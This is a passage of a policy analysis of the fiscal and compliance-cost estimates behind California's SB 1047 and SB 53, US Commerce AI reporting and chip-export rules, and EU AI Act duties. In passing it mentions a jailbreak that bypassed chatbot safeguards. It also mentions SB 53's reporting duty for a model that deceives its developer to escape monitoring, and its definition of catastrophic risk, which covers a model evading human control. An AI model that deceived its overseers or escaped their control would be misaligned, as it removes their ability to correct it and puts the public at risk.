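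Fiscal analyses of California bills include the state's own compliance costs. StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* describes the analysis of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions that the State Water Resources Control Board expected to cost it millions of dollars. SB 1047 and SB 53 regulate developers of frontier models, and California's government does not train such models, so the bills' fiscal analyses cover little besides the cost of administering the rules.

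### How SB 1047 moved costs between agencies

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The state's own costs depended on which agency did the work, and the responsible agency changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered an early version in April, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) records the later versions.

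| Version | Who would have overseen developers | CalCompute, a public computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | The state would create it |
| Summer 2024 | The same division, moved to the Government Operations Agency under a new board, with power to charge fees | The Department of Technology would hire consultants to create it |
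| Final | The Attorney General, with the Government Operations Agency writing regulations for the board to approve | A consortium would plan it, if the legislature provided money |

The final version saved the state money by creating no new division to staff and by having the state plan a computing cluster rather than build one. But it also dropped the fees. Fees shift a regulator's cost from taxpayers to developers, so removing them can make a bill look more expensive in a fiscal analysis even if the same people do the same work.

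The Assembly's appropriations committee approved SB 1047 on 15 August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *California advances AI regulation bill amid Silicon Valley concerns* (2024). By then the argument over the bill was mostly about private costs, which the committee did not have to estimate.

### The forecast that AI companies would leave

Three days before that vote, the consultancy Encina Advisors forecast severe economic damage in *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce posted on its website. The paper concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or move away.

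Encina did not calculate how large those portions would be, calling the potential loss difficult to quantify. It instead described the size of what California could lose. AI start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area had raised $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half the world total. Using an average wage of $215,968, Encina also estimated that 111,259 people in one research industry paid about $1.86 billion a year in state income tax. That industry category includes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences generally, so it also includes many laboratories that SB 1047 would never have affected.

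A forecast of lost revenue also requires an estimate of the share of those jobs that would leave. If 1% left, California would lose about $19 million a year in income tax, and if 10% left, about $186 million. Either loss would be several times what the state now expects to spend each year on the safety duties in SB 53, so Encina should have estimated the share properly. Encina also needed to explain how moving would help developers. If the law applied to any model on sale in California, a developer that moved to Texas would escape it only by giving up its Californian customers.

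Encina described a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion over ten years as a 32% increase, but the increase is 132%. The error matters little, because Encina did not know how much of the tax came from AI companies.

Encina's argument about start-ups relied on questions from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, about whether the $100 million limit included researchers' salaries, data purchases or earlier training runs, and whether a start-up that adapted somebody else's model had to count the cost of the original. These were fair questions, and a company near the limit would have had to pay lawyers to answer them. Few start-ups were near it, however. Encina's figures show 803 funding deals in the Bay Area in 2023, worth $34 million on average, or about a third of what a company would have to spend on training a single model before the bill applied. The average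 includes a few very large deals, but those did not go to the kind of small firm the argument suggests.

Encina's argument was stronger for large developers. In 2023, researchers had found an attack method that bypassed the safeguards of several leading chatbots. A developer might therefore be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk, and SB 1047 would then bar it from releasing the model. A blocked release could cost far more than an audit. But the bill's supporters wanted releases blocked if the risk was real, so the cost cannot be judged without estimating the danger, which Encina did not attempt.

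### What Newsom said about evidence

In his veto message, Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", in a passage the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the following July. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to large models even for basic functions, while ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

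Newsom asked for evidence about what AI systems can do and where they are heading, not for a comparison of costs and benefits. He worried that the bill could hold back innovation but gave no figure for what it would cost developers or the state.

He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting serious incidents. Incident reports could eventually supply some of the data that assessments of AI rules have lacked, but legislators weakened this part of SB 53 before passing it. The July 2025 version would have required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The final version requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Near misses are the most useful evidence about disasters that have not happened yet, and developers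 do not have to report many of them. They must still report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt.

### What SB 53 costs the state

SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish safety information but lets them choose their own methods. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state government summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Smaller developers must publish a simpler report on each new model. All of them must report critical safety incidents.

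The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated the state's costs on 20 August 2025. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review lists the governor's 2026–27 budget requests in its *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) and those for the Department of Technology in its *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026).

| Who does the work | Main task | Estimate in August 2025 | Request for 2026–27 |
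|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's Department of Justice | Enforcement and whistleblower reports | $1.1 million, then $2 million a year | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year |
| Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and risk summaries | None | $618,000 a year |
| Department of Technology | Yearly review of which developers the law should cover | None | $360,000 once, plus one manager's post |
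| Labor Commissioner and courts | Whistleblower cases and lawsuits | Unknown | No separate request |
| Government Operations Agency | Planning CalCompute | $2.5 million in total | No request on the April agenda |
| University of California | Possibly running CalCompute | Unknown, potentially significant | No separate request |

The August estimate includes no costs for the Office of Emergency Services because that version of the bill had developers report incidents to the Attorney General. Amendments on 5 September redirected those reports to that office and gave the Department of Technology its yearly review. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the August figures, which were for the earlier version, in its analysis for the Senate's final vote. The administration later confirmed that the analysis omitted the emergency office's costs because of late amendments.

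In August, the Department of Justice expected to need eight staff to receive and review incident reports, investigate, publish findings and enforce the law. After responsibility for incident reports moved elsewhere, it still asked for eight staff and slightly more money. Enforcement may always have been most of the work, or the department may have underestimated it. Budget staff described the request as roughly consistent with the earlier estimate. The amounts are similar, but the later request covers fewer duties.

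The three requests for safety duties total about $3.2 million in 2026–27, plus the manager's salary. After that, the two continuing amounts total $2.7 million a year, also excluding the manager's salary, compared with the $2 million that legislators saw in 2025. The increase is large in percentage terms but tiny relative to the state budget. The emergency office's $618,000 is about 0.13% of the money it was due to receive from the state's General Fund.

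These amounts are the governor's requests, not appropriations. In April, staff recommended that senators approve the Department of Technology's money. In March, they had recommended leaving the decisions on the other two agencies open.

### CalCompute is a separate expense

Much of the total in the August analysis is for CalCompute, a computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Attorney General's costs for the first two years and the Government Operations Agency's estimate add up to $5.6 million, of which 45% would go toward planning the cluster. The total therefore considerably overstates the cost of regulating frontier AI.

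The planning estimate was also rough. The Government Operations Agency could not break down its $2.5 million figure, though it expected to rely on contract workers because the bill allowed so little time. Committee staff estimated between the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and the low millions. Building and running the cluster would cost much more, but nobody had a figure for it. The July version of the bill would have required the consortium to estimate that cost in its report, so the planning money, up to $2.5 million, would have partly funded that estimate.

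The legislature can also leave CalCompute unfunded without affecting the safety rules. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the CalCompute provisions take effect only once the legislature appropriates money for them. The April 2026 agenda included requests from the Government Operations Agency for education grants and a civil rights office, but none for CalCompute. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027 if the legislature funds it. The duties on developers took effect on 1 January 2026 and do not depend on an appropriation.

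### What developers pay under SB 53

A coalition led by the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, argued that the bill would impose no burden on smaller companies and little on large ones, because the large ones already did most of what it required. The European Commission used the same business-as-usual argument for the AI Act, but the coalition, unlike the Commission, gave no percentage.

If that is right, the bill costs little and at first changes little. Its main value is then that it stops developers from quietly abandoning their promises when a competitor gets ahead. Legislators cut the maximum penalty for doing so from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

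A rough calculation supports the claim that the paperwork is affordable. If a developer needed ten full-time employees to comply, at the average wage Encina reported, their wages would total about $2.2 million a year. That is 0.43% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The estimate leaves out benefits, lawyers and any product delays. Still, a developer would need several times as many staff before the cost became a serious reason to leave the state. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, which could have cost developers more than any other part of that bill.

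| Claim | Who made it | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Much of California's AI industry would close or leave under SB 1047 | Encina Advisors | No calculation |
| One research industry pays $1.86 billion in state income tax | Encina Advisors | A calculation that includes many companies outside AI |
| Start-ups could come under SB 1047 | Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Encina | Unclear wording in the bill |
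| SB 53 adds little to what large developers already do | The Secure AI Project's coalition | Companies' voluntary commitments, with no figures |

Legislators negotiated over individual duties without adequate figures on their costs and benefits. They dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030, and the appropriations analysis did not estimate what an audit would have cost a developer or how much it might have reduced risk. Dropping the audits could save the state only the time officials would have spent on the auditors' summaries.

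### Fifty people or $1 billion

SB 53 does put numbers on catastrophe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the definition in September. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

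- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form and harm from lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes losses in share value, so if a rogue model caused a market crash that cut the value of shares by $500 billion, that loss alone would not count.

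These numbers decide which dangers a developer has to consider. They do not estimate how much harm anyone expects, as three hypothetical models illustrate.

| What the model might do in a year | Expected deaths | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A 1-in-100 chance of helping with a chemical attack that kills 60 people | 0.6 | Yes, if the risk is foreseeable and material |
| A 1-in-10,000 chance of helping with a pandemic that kills a million | 100 | Yes, on the same condition |
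| Giving bad medical advice that contributes to 1,000 separate deaths | 1,000 | No |

The third model has by far the highest expected death toll, but it doesn't qualify because its deaths occur in separate incidents and involve none of the three kinds of conduct. The other two qualify, although the expected death toll of one is more than 160 times that of the other. The definition accounts for probability only through the word "material", and the law sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material.

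In the July draft, the threshold was more than 100 people, and it could be reached through a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. The threshold is now more than 50, so the law covers an attack that kills 60 people, which the July draft would not have covered. But it may no longer cover three linked attacks that kill 40 people each, because no single attack exceeds 50. These changes did not require anyone to revise their estimate of the danger.

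Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million each, but this is not a value of a statistical life, because the definition counts a serious injury the same as a death and the same division would have given $10 million in July. Under the four treatments used here, the law bounds catastrophic harm by setting a threshold. The appropriations analysis only names it, because staff mentioned catastrophic risk without giving a figure. The threshold can still serve as an input to a break-even calculation if somebody supplies the probability.

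### A regulator costing tens of millions

Alexander Oldham filed a proposed ballot measure in December 2025 that would have given California a much stronger regulator, a seven-member AI Safety Commission. The commission would have had power to review companies' safety plans, carry out audits, issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in an AI system's capabilities. Fines could have reached 20% of a company's revenue from California.

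State law requires a fiscal estimate for such measures too. In a letter of 20 January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's Director of Finance estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, roughly three to thirty times the amount requested for SB 53's safety duties. Most of the difference arises because the commission would have needed its own experts to judge whether a company's plan was good enough, whereas officials under SB 53 mainly receive documents and sue companies that break the rules.

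Companies would have paid for most of this through registration fees, yearly assessments and penalties. The assessments could be up to 0.5% of a company's California revenue or, in some cases, of its research spending there. Based on revenue alone, raising $30 million a year at that rate would require the regulated companies to have $6 billion in combined California revenue. Because fees pass through the state's accounts, the letter includes one private cost that the SB 53 analysis could not. The estimate leaves out the companies' own spending on safety plans and any disaster the commission might have prevented.

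The letter also covers a possible cost that the SB 53 analysis leaves out, a fall in state and local tax revenue if AI companies moved research or investment elsewhere. The Legislative Analyst's Office called this uncertain and gave no figure. Encina based its forecast on the same mechanism. The office's caution fits the evidence better, because neither had an estimate of how companies would respond.

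Oldham could begin collecting the required 546,651 signatures on 4 February, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records that he withdrew the measure on 26 February, so it never reached voters.

A related measure would have created a board to oversee research nonprofits that had become for-profit companies. Any of these companies developing advanced AI would have needed the board's approval before materially expanding their technology's capabilities. The official estimate of the board's cost ranged from millions of dollars a year to the low hundreds of millions, which was too wide to be of much use to voters. The California Secretary of State lists the measure as having failed in August 2026.

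## Burden estimates in US federal rules on AI reporting and chip exports

California's budget analysts estimated what SB 53 would cost the state. The US Commerce Department's estimates for its own AI measures were narrower, covering only the time companies would spend on forms. In September 2024 it proposed that AI developers report on their most powerful models, and it expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year. In January 2025 it limited exports of AI chips worldwide and expected 800 extra submissions. Officials justified both measures partly by the danger that AI could help people make biological and other weapons, but neither measure came with an estimate of how much it would reduce that danger.

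### Why neither measure got a full analysis

A paperwork estimate, unlike a full regulatory impact analysis, counts only the time and money spent supplying information. Suppose an exporter spends two hours applying for a licence to sell $300 million of chips, and officials refuse it. The paperwork burden is two hours, the same as if they had approved it. The estimate excludes both the lost sale and any benefit from keeping the chips out of a weapons programme.

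Executive Order 12866 requires a full analysis only for the largest rules. The threshold is usually $100 million a year, but President Biden had temporarily raised it to $200 million when Commerce published these two measures. Commerce labelled both "significant" but did not place them in the top category. Agencies must still give OIRA a shorter assessment of costs and benefits for rules with that label.

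Security rules can also skip parts of the usual process.

| Usual requirement | What is exempt | Effect on the chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a proposal and invite comments first (Administrative Procedure Act) | Military and foreign affairs functions and, under a 2018 law, export controls | Commerce invited comments only after issuing the rule |
| Analyse the effects on small businesses (Regulatory Flexibility Act) | Rules that need no published proposal | Commerce did no such analysis |
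| Assess costs and benefits for OIRA (Executive Order 12866) | Military and foreign affairs functions, except trade in non-defence goods | The requirement still applied |

The exemption from small-business analysis follows automatically from the exemption from public comment, so one decision removed both requirements. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also shields export controls from most court challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes it less likely that a judge will examine the evidence. Despite these exemptions, Commerce had to weigh the chip rule's costs and benefits, because AI chips are mostly commercial goods. A security rule issued today would also be exempt from President Trump's order to identify ten rules for repeal for each new one, because the order excludes rules on national security and foreign affairs.

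Some of this is reasonable. If officials announced a chip control months in advance, buyers in China could stockpile chips before it took effect. Commerce can also consult in other ways. For its 2022 and 2023 chip rules, it worked with six other agencies and asked industry for feedback, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But the need to keep a rule's timing secret does not explain why an agency would publish no cost estimate once the rule is out.

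### The proposal on reporting by AI developers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed the reporting rule in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal carried out an October 2023 executive order by President Biden and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence.

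Two activities would have triggered a report. One was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. The other was acquiring or building a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with its machines connected at more than 300 gigabits a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, though real training runs are much slower.

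Companies would have told the bureau each quarter about any such activity planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests. Companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped these activities would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

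The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at first, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents but gave no wage or dollar cost. The table divides those hours among different numbers of companies and prices them at $104 an hour, which is the average annual wage in Encina's report on California divided by the hours in a full-time year.

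| Companies reporting | Hours each, per year | Wage cost each, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | $35,000 |
| 10 | 500 | $52,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | $104,000 |

The total is about $520,000 whatever the number of companies. The bureau's two estimates conflict at the low end, because with zero companies the total would be zero hours, not 5,000. It is also unclear whether "new respondents" included the companies that had already answered a mandatory survey in January 2024. If it did not, and some of the 15 had answered, the burden on each remaining company would be higher.

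The estimate of 333 hours a year for each of the 15 companies equals about two weeks of one person's time each quarter. That seems low for answers that lawyers and security staff would have to check, but even five times as many hours would cost only $2.6 million in total. The estimate rightly leaves out the cost of safety tests, because the proposal required companies only to report test results, not to run tests. It also leaves out the risk of a leak, though the bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. A thief who learned how a developer guards its model weights could cause damage far greater than the estimated reporting cost of $520,000.

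### What the government wanted to know

Much of the bureau's case concerned the defence industry. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were starting to use AI, and officials wanted to know how many American companies could supply advanced models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable them. On this reasoning, a report might lead the government to subsidise a model it needed.

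To get warning of dangerous abilities, the bureau would also have required companies to report tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could replicate itself. The proposal therefore named catastrophic risk, but the bureau estimated neither the chance of an attack nor how many people it might kill. The computing thresholds determine only which companies report, so they set no upper limit on the harm considered.

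A report would have prevented an attack only if officials learned something from it and acted. The bureau wrote that it might direct investment towards counteracting a dangerous ability, but did not say what test result would prompt this. To value the benefit, an official would have needed to estimate how likely a report was to reveal a danger the government did not know about, and how much a response would help. The order also set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological data, but the bureau left those models to a separate survey, so the 5,000 hours exclude some of the models most relevant to engineered pandemics.

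The proposal never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump rescinded the order it was based on in January 2025, according to a GAO report on the government's own use of AI.

### How the diffusion rule rationed chips

A week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a far more ambitious measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed this requirement according to how much the bureau trusted the destination.

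| Destination | Chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Japan and the UK | Usually no licence, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the conditions | Usually no licence |
| Most other countries | About 1,700 a year for each buyer without a licence, and about 50,000 for each country under licence from 2025 to 2027 | Likely refusal for local companies |
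| China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries | Likely refusal | Likely refusal |

The numbers of chips are approximate because the bureau set its limits in "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each calculation. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million units, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is about 10²⁰ operations a second with 8-bit calculations. A country's three-year allocation was therefore about enough for one cluster of the size that American companies would have had to report.

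A government could get its country's chip allocation doubled by giving the United States security assurances. Data centre operators that met strict security conditions could apply for "validated" status, which let them buy much larger quantities.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. Customers abroad could still use the most advanced American models over the internet.

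### From 800 submissions to a number of hours

The bureau predicted 800 additional paperwork submissions and listed four existing types of form or record with the time each takes. It did not say how many of the 800 belonged to each type or give a total in hours or dollars, but a range can still be calculated easily from these figures.

| If all 800 submissions were | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
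| Electronic shipping records | 3 minutes | 40 hours |
| Applications through the bureau's licensing system | 29.6 minutes | 395 hours |
| Filings for licence exceptions | 1.5 hours | 1,200 hours |
| All of the above, plus a minute of record-keeping | About 2 hours | 1,650 hours |

Even the last row comes to about $170,000 at $104 an hour. By this measure, a rule that limited chip sales to most of the world's countries cost at most a third as much as asking up to 15 companies to answer questions. Paperwork is a poor measure of the size of a rule. The 29.6 minutes cover an application, but not the months a customer might wait for a decision. The estimate for the 800 submissions also leaves out the money a data centre operator seeking validated status would have had to spend on security, and the notice it would in some cases have had to give the bureau 180 days before receiving chips at a new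 site.

The bureau discussed wider economic effects but did not quantify them. It accepted that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trusted foreign companies could buy chips in large quantities. It predicted that trade in AI models and advanced chips would continue "largely unimpeded". It exempted open-weight models after concluding that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks". Its reasons were that small firms and safety researchers depended on these models and that the best closed models were more capable.

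The bureau made that last judgement, which weighs costs against benefits, without putting a value on either. It may well have been correct in January 2025, when no known open-weight model had used more than 10²⁶ operations. But without those values, nobody could tell how much more capable an open model would have to become before the answer changed.

The bureau published no separate cost-benefit document with the rule. In May 2025, the rule's official record listed 67 public comments and no supporting documents (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Commerce may have given OIRA the shorter assessment that a significant rule requires, but the rule itself includes only the paperwork estimate.

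### Lost sales

Chipmakers worried more about losing customers than about paperwork. Their lobby group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that the limits would have the "perverse effect" of pushing buyers towards suppliers outside the United States, even those with inferior technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The association also complained that the trusted group left out more than 20 NATO allies. The correct number is 19, but the bureau's general criteria do not make clear why two of them, Poland and the Czech Republic, failed to qualify.

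How much chipmakers would lose depends on whether other customers buy the chips that a restricted country cannot. If a country wants 80,000 chips over three years at $30,000 each but can get only 50,000, the rule blocks $900 million in sales. If chips are scarce and other customers buy all 30,000, the seller loses nothing, though the country still loses the use of them. If nobody else wants them, the seller loses the full $900 million, and a foreign rival may permanently gain a customer. At that price, losing sales of about 6,700 chips a year would have reached the $200 million threshold for a full analysis at the time.

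A different export control gives some idea of the amounts involved. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia had a strong incentive to publicise its losses, but exaggerating them in its accounts would have been risky. The figures cannot simply be applied to the diffusion rule, because Nvidia made the H20 for a single market and could not easily sell it elsewhere.

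Defending its own rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave two replies to worries about trade. It said that ordinary buyers would rarely reach a limit, since about 1,700 chips a year is far more than most companies need, and that large buyers could qualify for more by improving their security. It also argued that controls on China alone would be evaded, citing reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in other countries. The second reply is a good reason for some control over third countries, but it does not show that 50,000 chips was the right number for each of them. The same default applied to small countries and to one as populous as India, which suggests that nobody had based it on local demand or risk.

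### Weapons of mass destruction in the diffusion rule

The bureau described catastrophic misuse in more detail than any of the European or Californian assessments. It cited US intelligence and homeland security reports that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. A model trained on chemical or biological data, for example, could give them instructions and help them fix mistakes. The bureau wanted model weights stored only under strict security because a thief could copy them anywhere in the world within moments.

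The bureau expected the rule to reduce the number of hostile groups that get the most advanced models, and to give developers time to understand each generation's risks and build safeguards before its weights spread. Both effects are plausible, but the bureau gave no probability for either. The rule's benefit is only the reduction in risk compared with having no rule. Without it, a hostile group might have stolen the weights from a data centre in the United States or waited a year for an open model of similar ability.

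The diffusion rule also mentions catastrophic harm without putting a monetary value on it. The rule limits how much computing power a country can import as chips. Computing power is one cause of the risk, but a modest number of chips can still run a dangerous model that someone else trained.

### A press release instead of a repeal

OIRA announced on 7 May 2025 that it had received a notice to rescind the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025). On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce said in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule and promised not to enforce it in the meantime. The bureau also indicated that it would write a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

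A year later, on 12 May 2026, the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That day, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO considered whether the press release was subject to the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and lets Congress vote to reject them. GAO concluded that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule, because it suspended legal requirements for everyone.

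The Congressional Review Act also requires an agency to send GAO any cost-benefit analysis it has done, but does not require it to do one. Yet dropping export limits can affect sales and risks as much as imposing them. If the original rule would have cost chipmakers $900 million and made an attack slightly less likely, dropping it saves them that money but gives up the protection.

The replacement has moved slowly. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that the bureau sent OIRA a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" in February 2026. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda described a plan to rescind only "portions" of the diffusion rule and put a more streamlined system in place. The agenda classed this plan as "Other Significant", below the category that needs a full analysis, so Commerce did not expect one for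 the repeal either.

### Early access to models in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which AI companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned to service on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

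Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The argument is persuasive on incentives, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to volunteer for early-access review. But the arrangement lacks the published criteria, deadlines and appeals process of a formal licensing system, so companies cannot easily predict what a review will cost them.

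The measures also took forms that need little or no published analysis. Executive Order 12866 applies to agency rules that bind everyone in a given position, so it does not cover a president's own order, a voluntary framework or an instruction to one company. No cost-benefit analysis of the framework or of the action against Anthropic appears to be public, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that officials were withholding information about the framework itself. The four treatments of catastrophic harm cannot be applied to these measures because there is no published assessment to classify.

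Here too, paperwork could be a small part of the total effect. Suppose a developer needs 100 hours to arrange access for government testers, and its new model would earn $300 million in its first month. At $104 an hour, the paperwork costs about $10,000. If a 30-day wait permanently loses the developer half of that month's sales, the delay costs it $150 million. Customers also lose a month's use of the model. But 30 days of testing might reveal that the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer could fix the problem before release. The diffusion rule at least specified how many chips companies could sell and included the reasons for those limits. Outsiders cannot yet estimate even how many models the 2026 framework will delay.

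## EU rules for general-purpose AI without a dedicated assessment

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable AI models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission finished its impact assessment in 2021, before the Act contained any duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those duties later, and no published assessment covers them, so there is no official estimate of what they cost or how much harm they prevent.

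### How the duties entered the law

When the Commission drafted the AI Act, most AI systems did a single job, such as processing loan applications or spotting defective parts. Brundage and Ball point out in *On the EU AI Code of Practice* that ChatGPT and similar systems appeared after lawmakers had negotiated much of the text. Lawmakers added a placeholder on "general-purpose AI models" instead of starting again, and left the details for later.

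In its negotiating position of December 2022, the Council, which represents national governments, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. These requirements would take effect only after the Commission had adapted them in a later act, following a consultation and a detailed impact assessment.

Parliament preferred to write the duties into the law itself. Its June 2023 text, which The Future Society reproduces, covered every developer of a "foundation model", a term for much the same kind of model as "general-purpose AI". It would have required them to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, keep the model secure, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

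The final negotiations began on 6 December 2023. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Negotiators settled the issue within the first 22 hours, and Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. It prevailed only in part, because compulsory evaluations and risk reduction apply only to models with "systemic risk". SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* described the general-purpose rules as a substantial change from the Commission's proposal.

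### Whether anyone assessed the change

The Commission had proposed that Parliament and the Council carry out impact assessments themselves, according to Agence Europe's *Council adopts interinstitutional agreement* (2015). Parliament and the Council agreed to assess the impact of their substantial amendments only when they see fit. Under the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for an Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Regulation* (2015), which became binding in 2016, each also decides for itself what counts as "substantial".

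The Council of the European Union did not assess the duties for general-purpose AI. It has been able to hire contractors for such assessments since 2017, but nobody has ever asked it to, according to its *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026). Parliament could also have commissioned a study, as it later did from Hacker on the AI liability proposal. No comparable study of Parliament's amendments on general-purpose AI appears to be public.

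There is no sign that the Commission supplemented its own assessment, though it could have. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that the 2021 assessment did not cover duties introduced during the negotiations. It gives the example of a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, but does not mention the duties for general-purpose AI.

Skipping an assessment does not by itself make a law invalid. The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2025) describes two rulings from 2024. In January the EU's General Court held that the agreement creates no definite obligation to assess amendments. In October the Court of Justice annulled a transport rule because Parliament and the Council could not produce the basic data behind it. The rule required vehicles to return to an operational centre, and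 lawmakers had added it during negotiations. A developer challenging the general-purpose duties would therefore have to show that lawmakers lacked sufficient information.

### Two tiers of duty

The first tier covers all general-purpose models. Commission guidance identifies these mainly by a training threshold of 10²³ computing operations. Developers must document the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation.

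The second tier covers models with systemic risk. Their developers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and cyberattack.

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California's SB 53, the definition sets no threshold for harm in deaths or money.

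The law presumes that a model belongs in the second tier if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* explains that a developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model lacks the relevant capabilities or that it poses no systemic risk despite having them.

The Future Society counted two models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. By July 2025 there were about 33, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025). Soder and Prović see a discrepancy between that number and the 5–15 companies the rules were meant to cover, but both figures could be right because one company can have several models. Estimating the total cost still requires a forecast of the number of models, and a forecast based on the 2023 count would have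 been badly out of date within two years.

### Which safety tasks cost money

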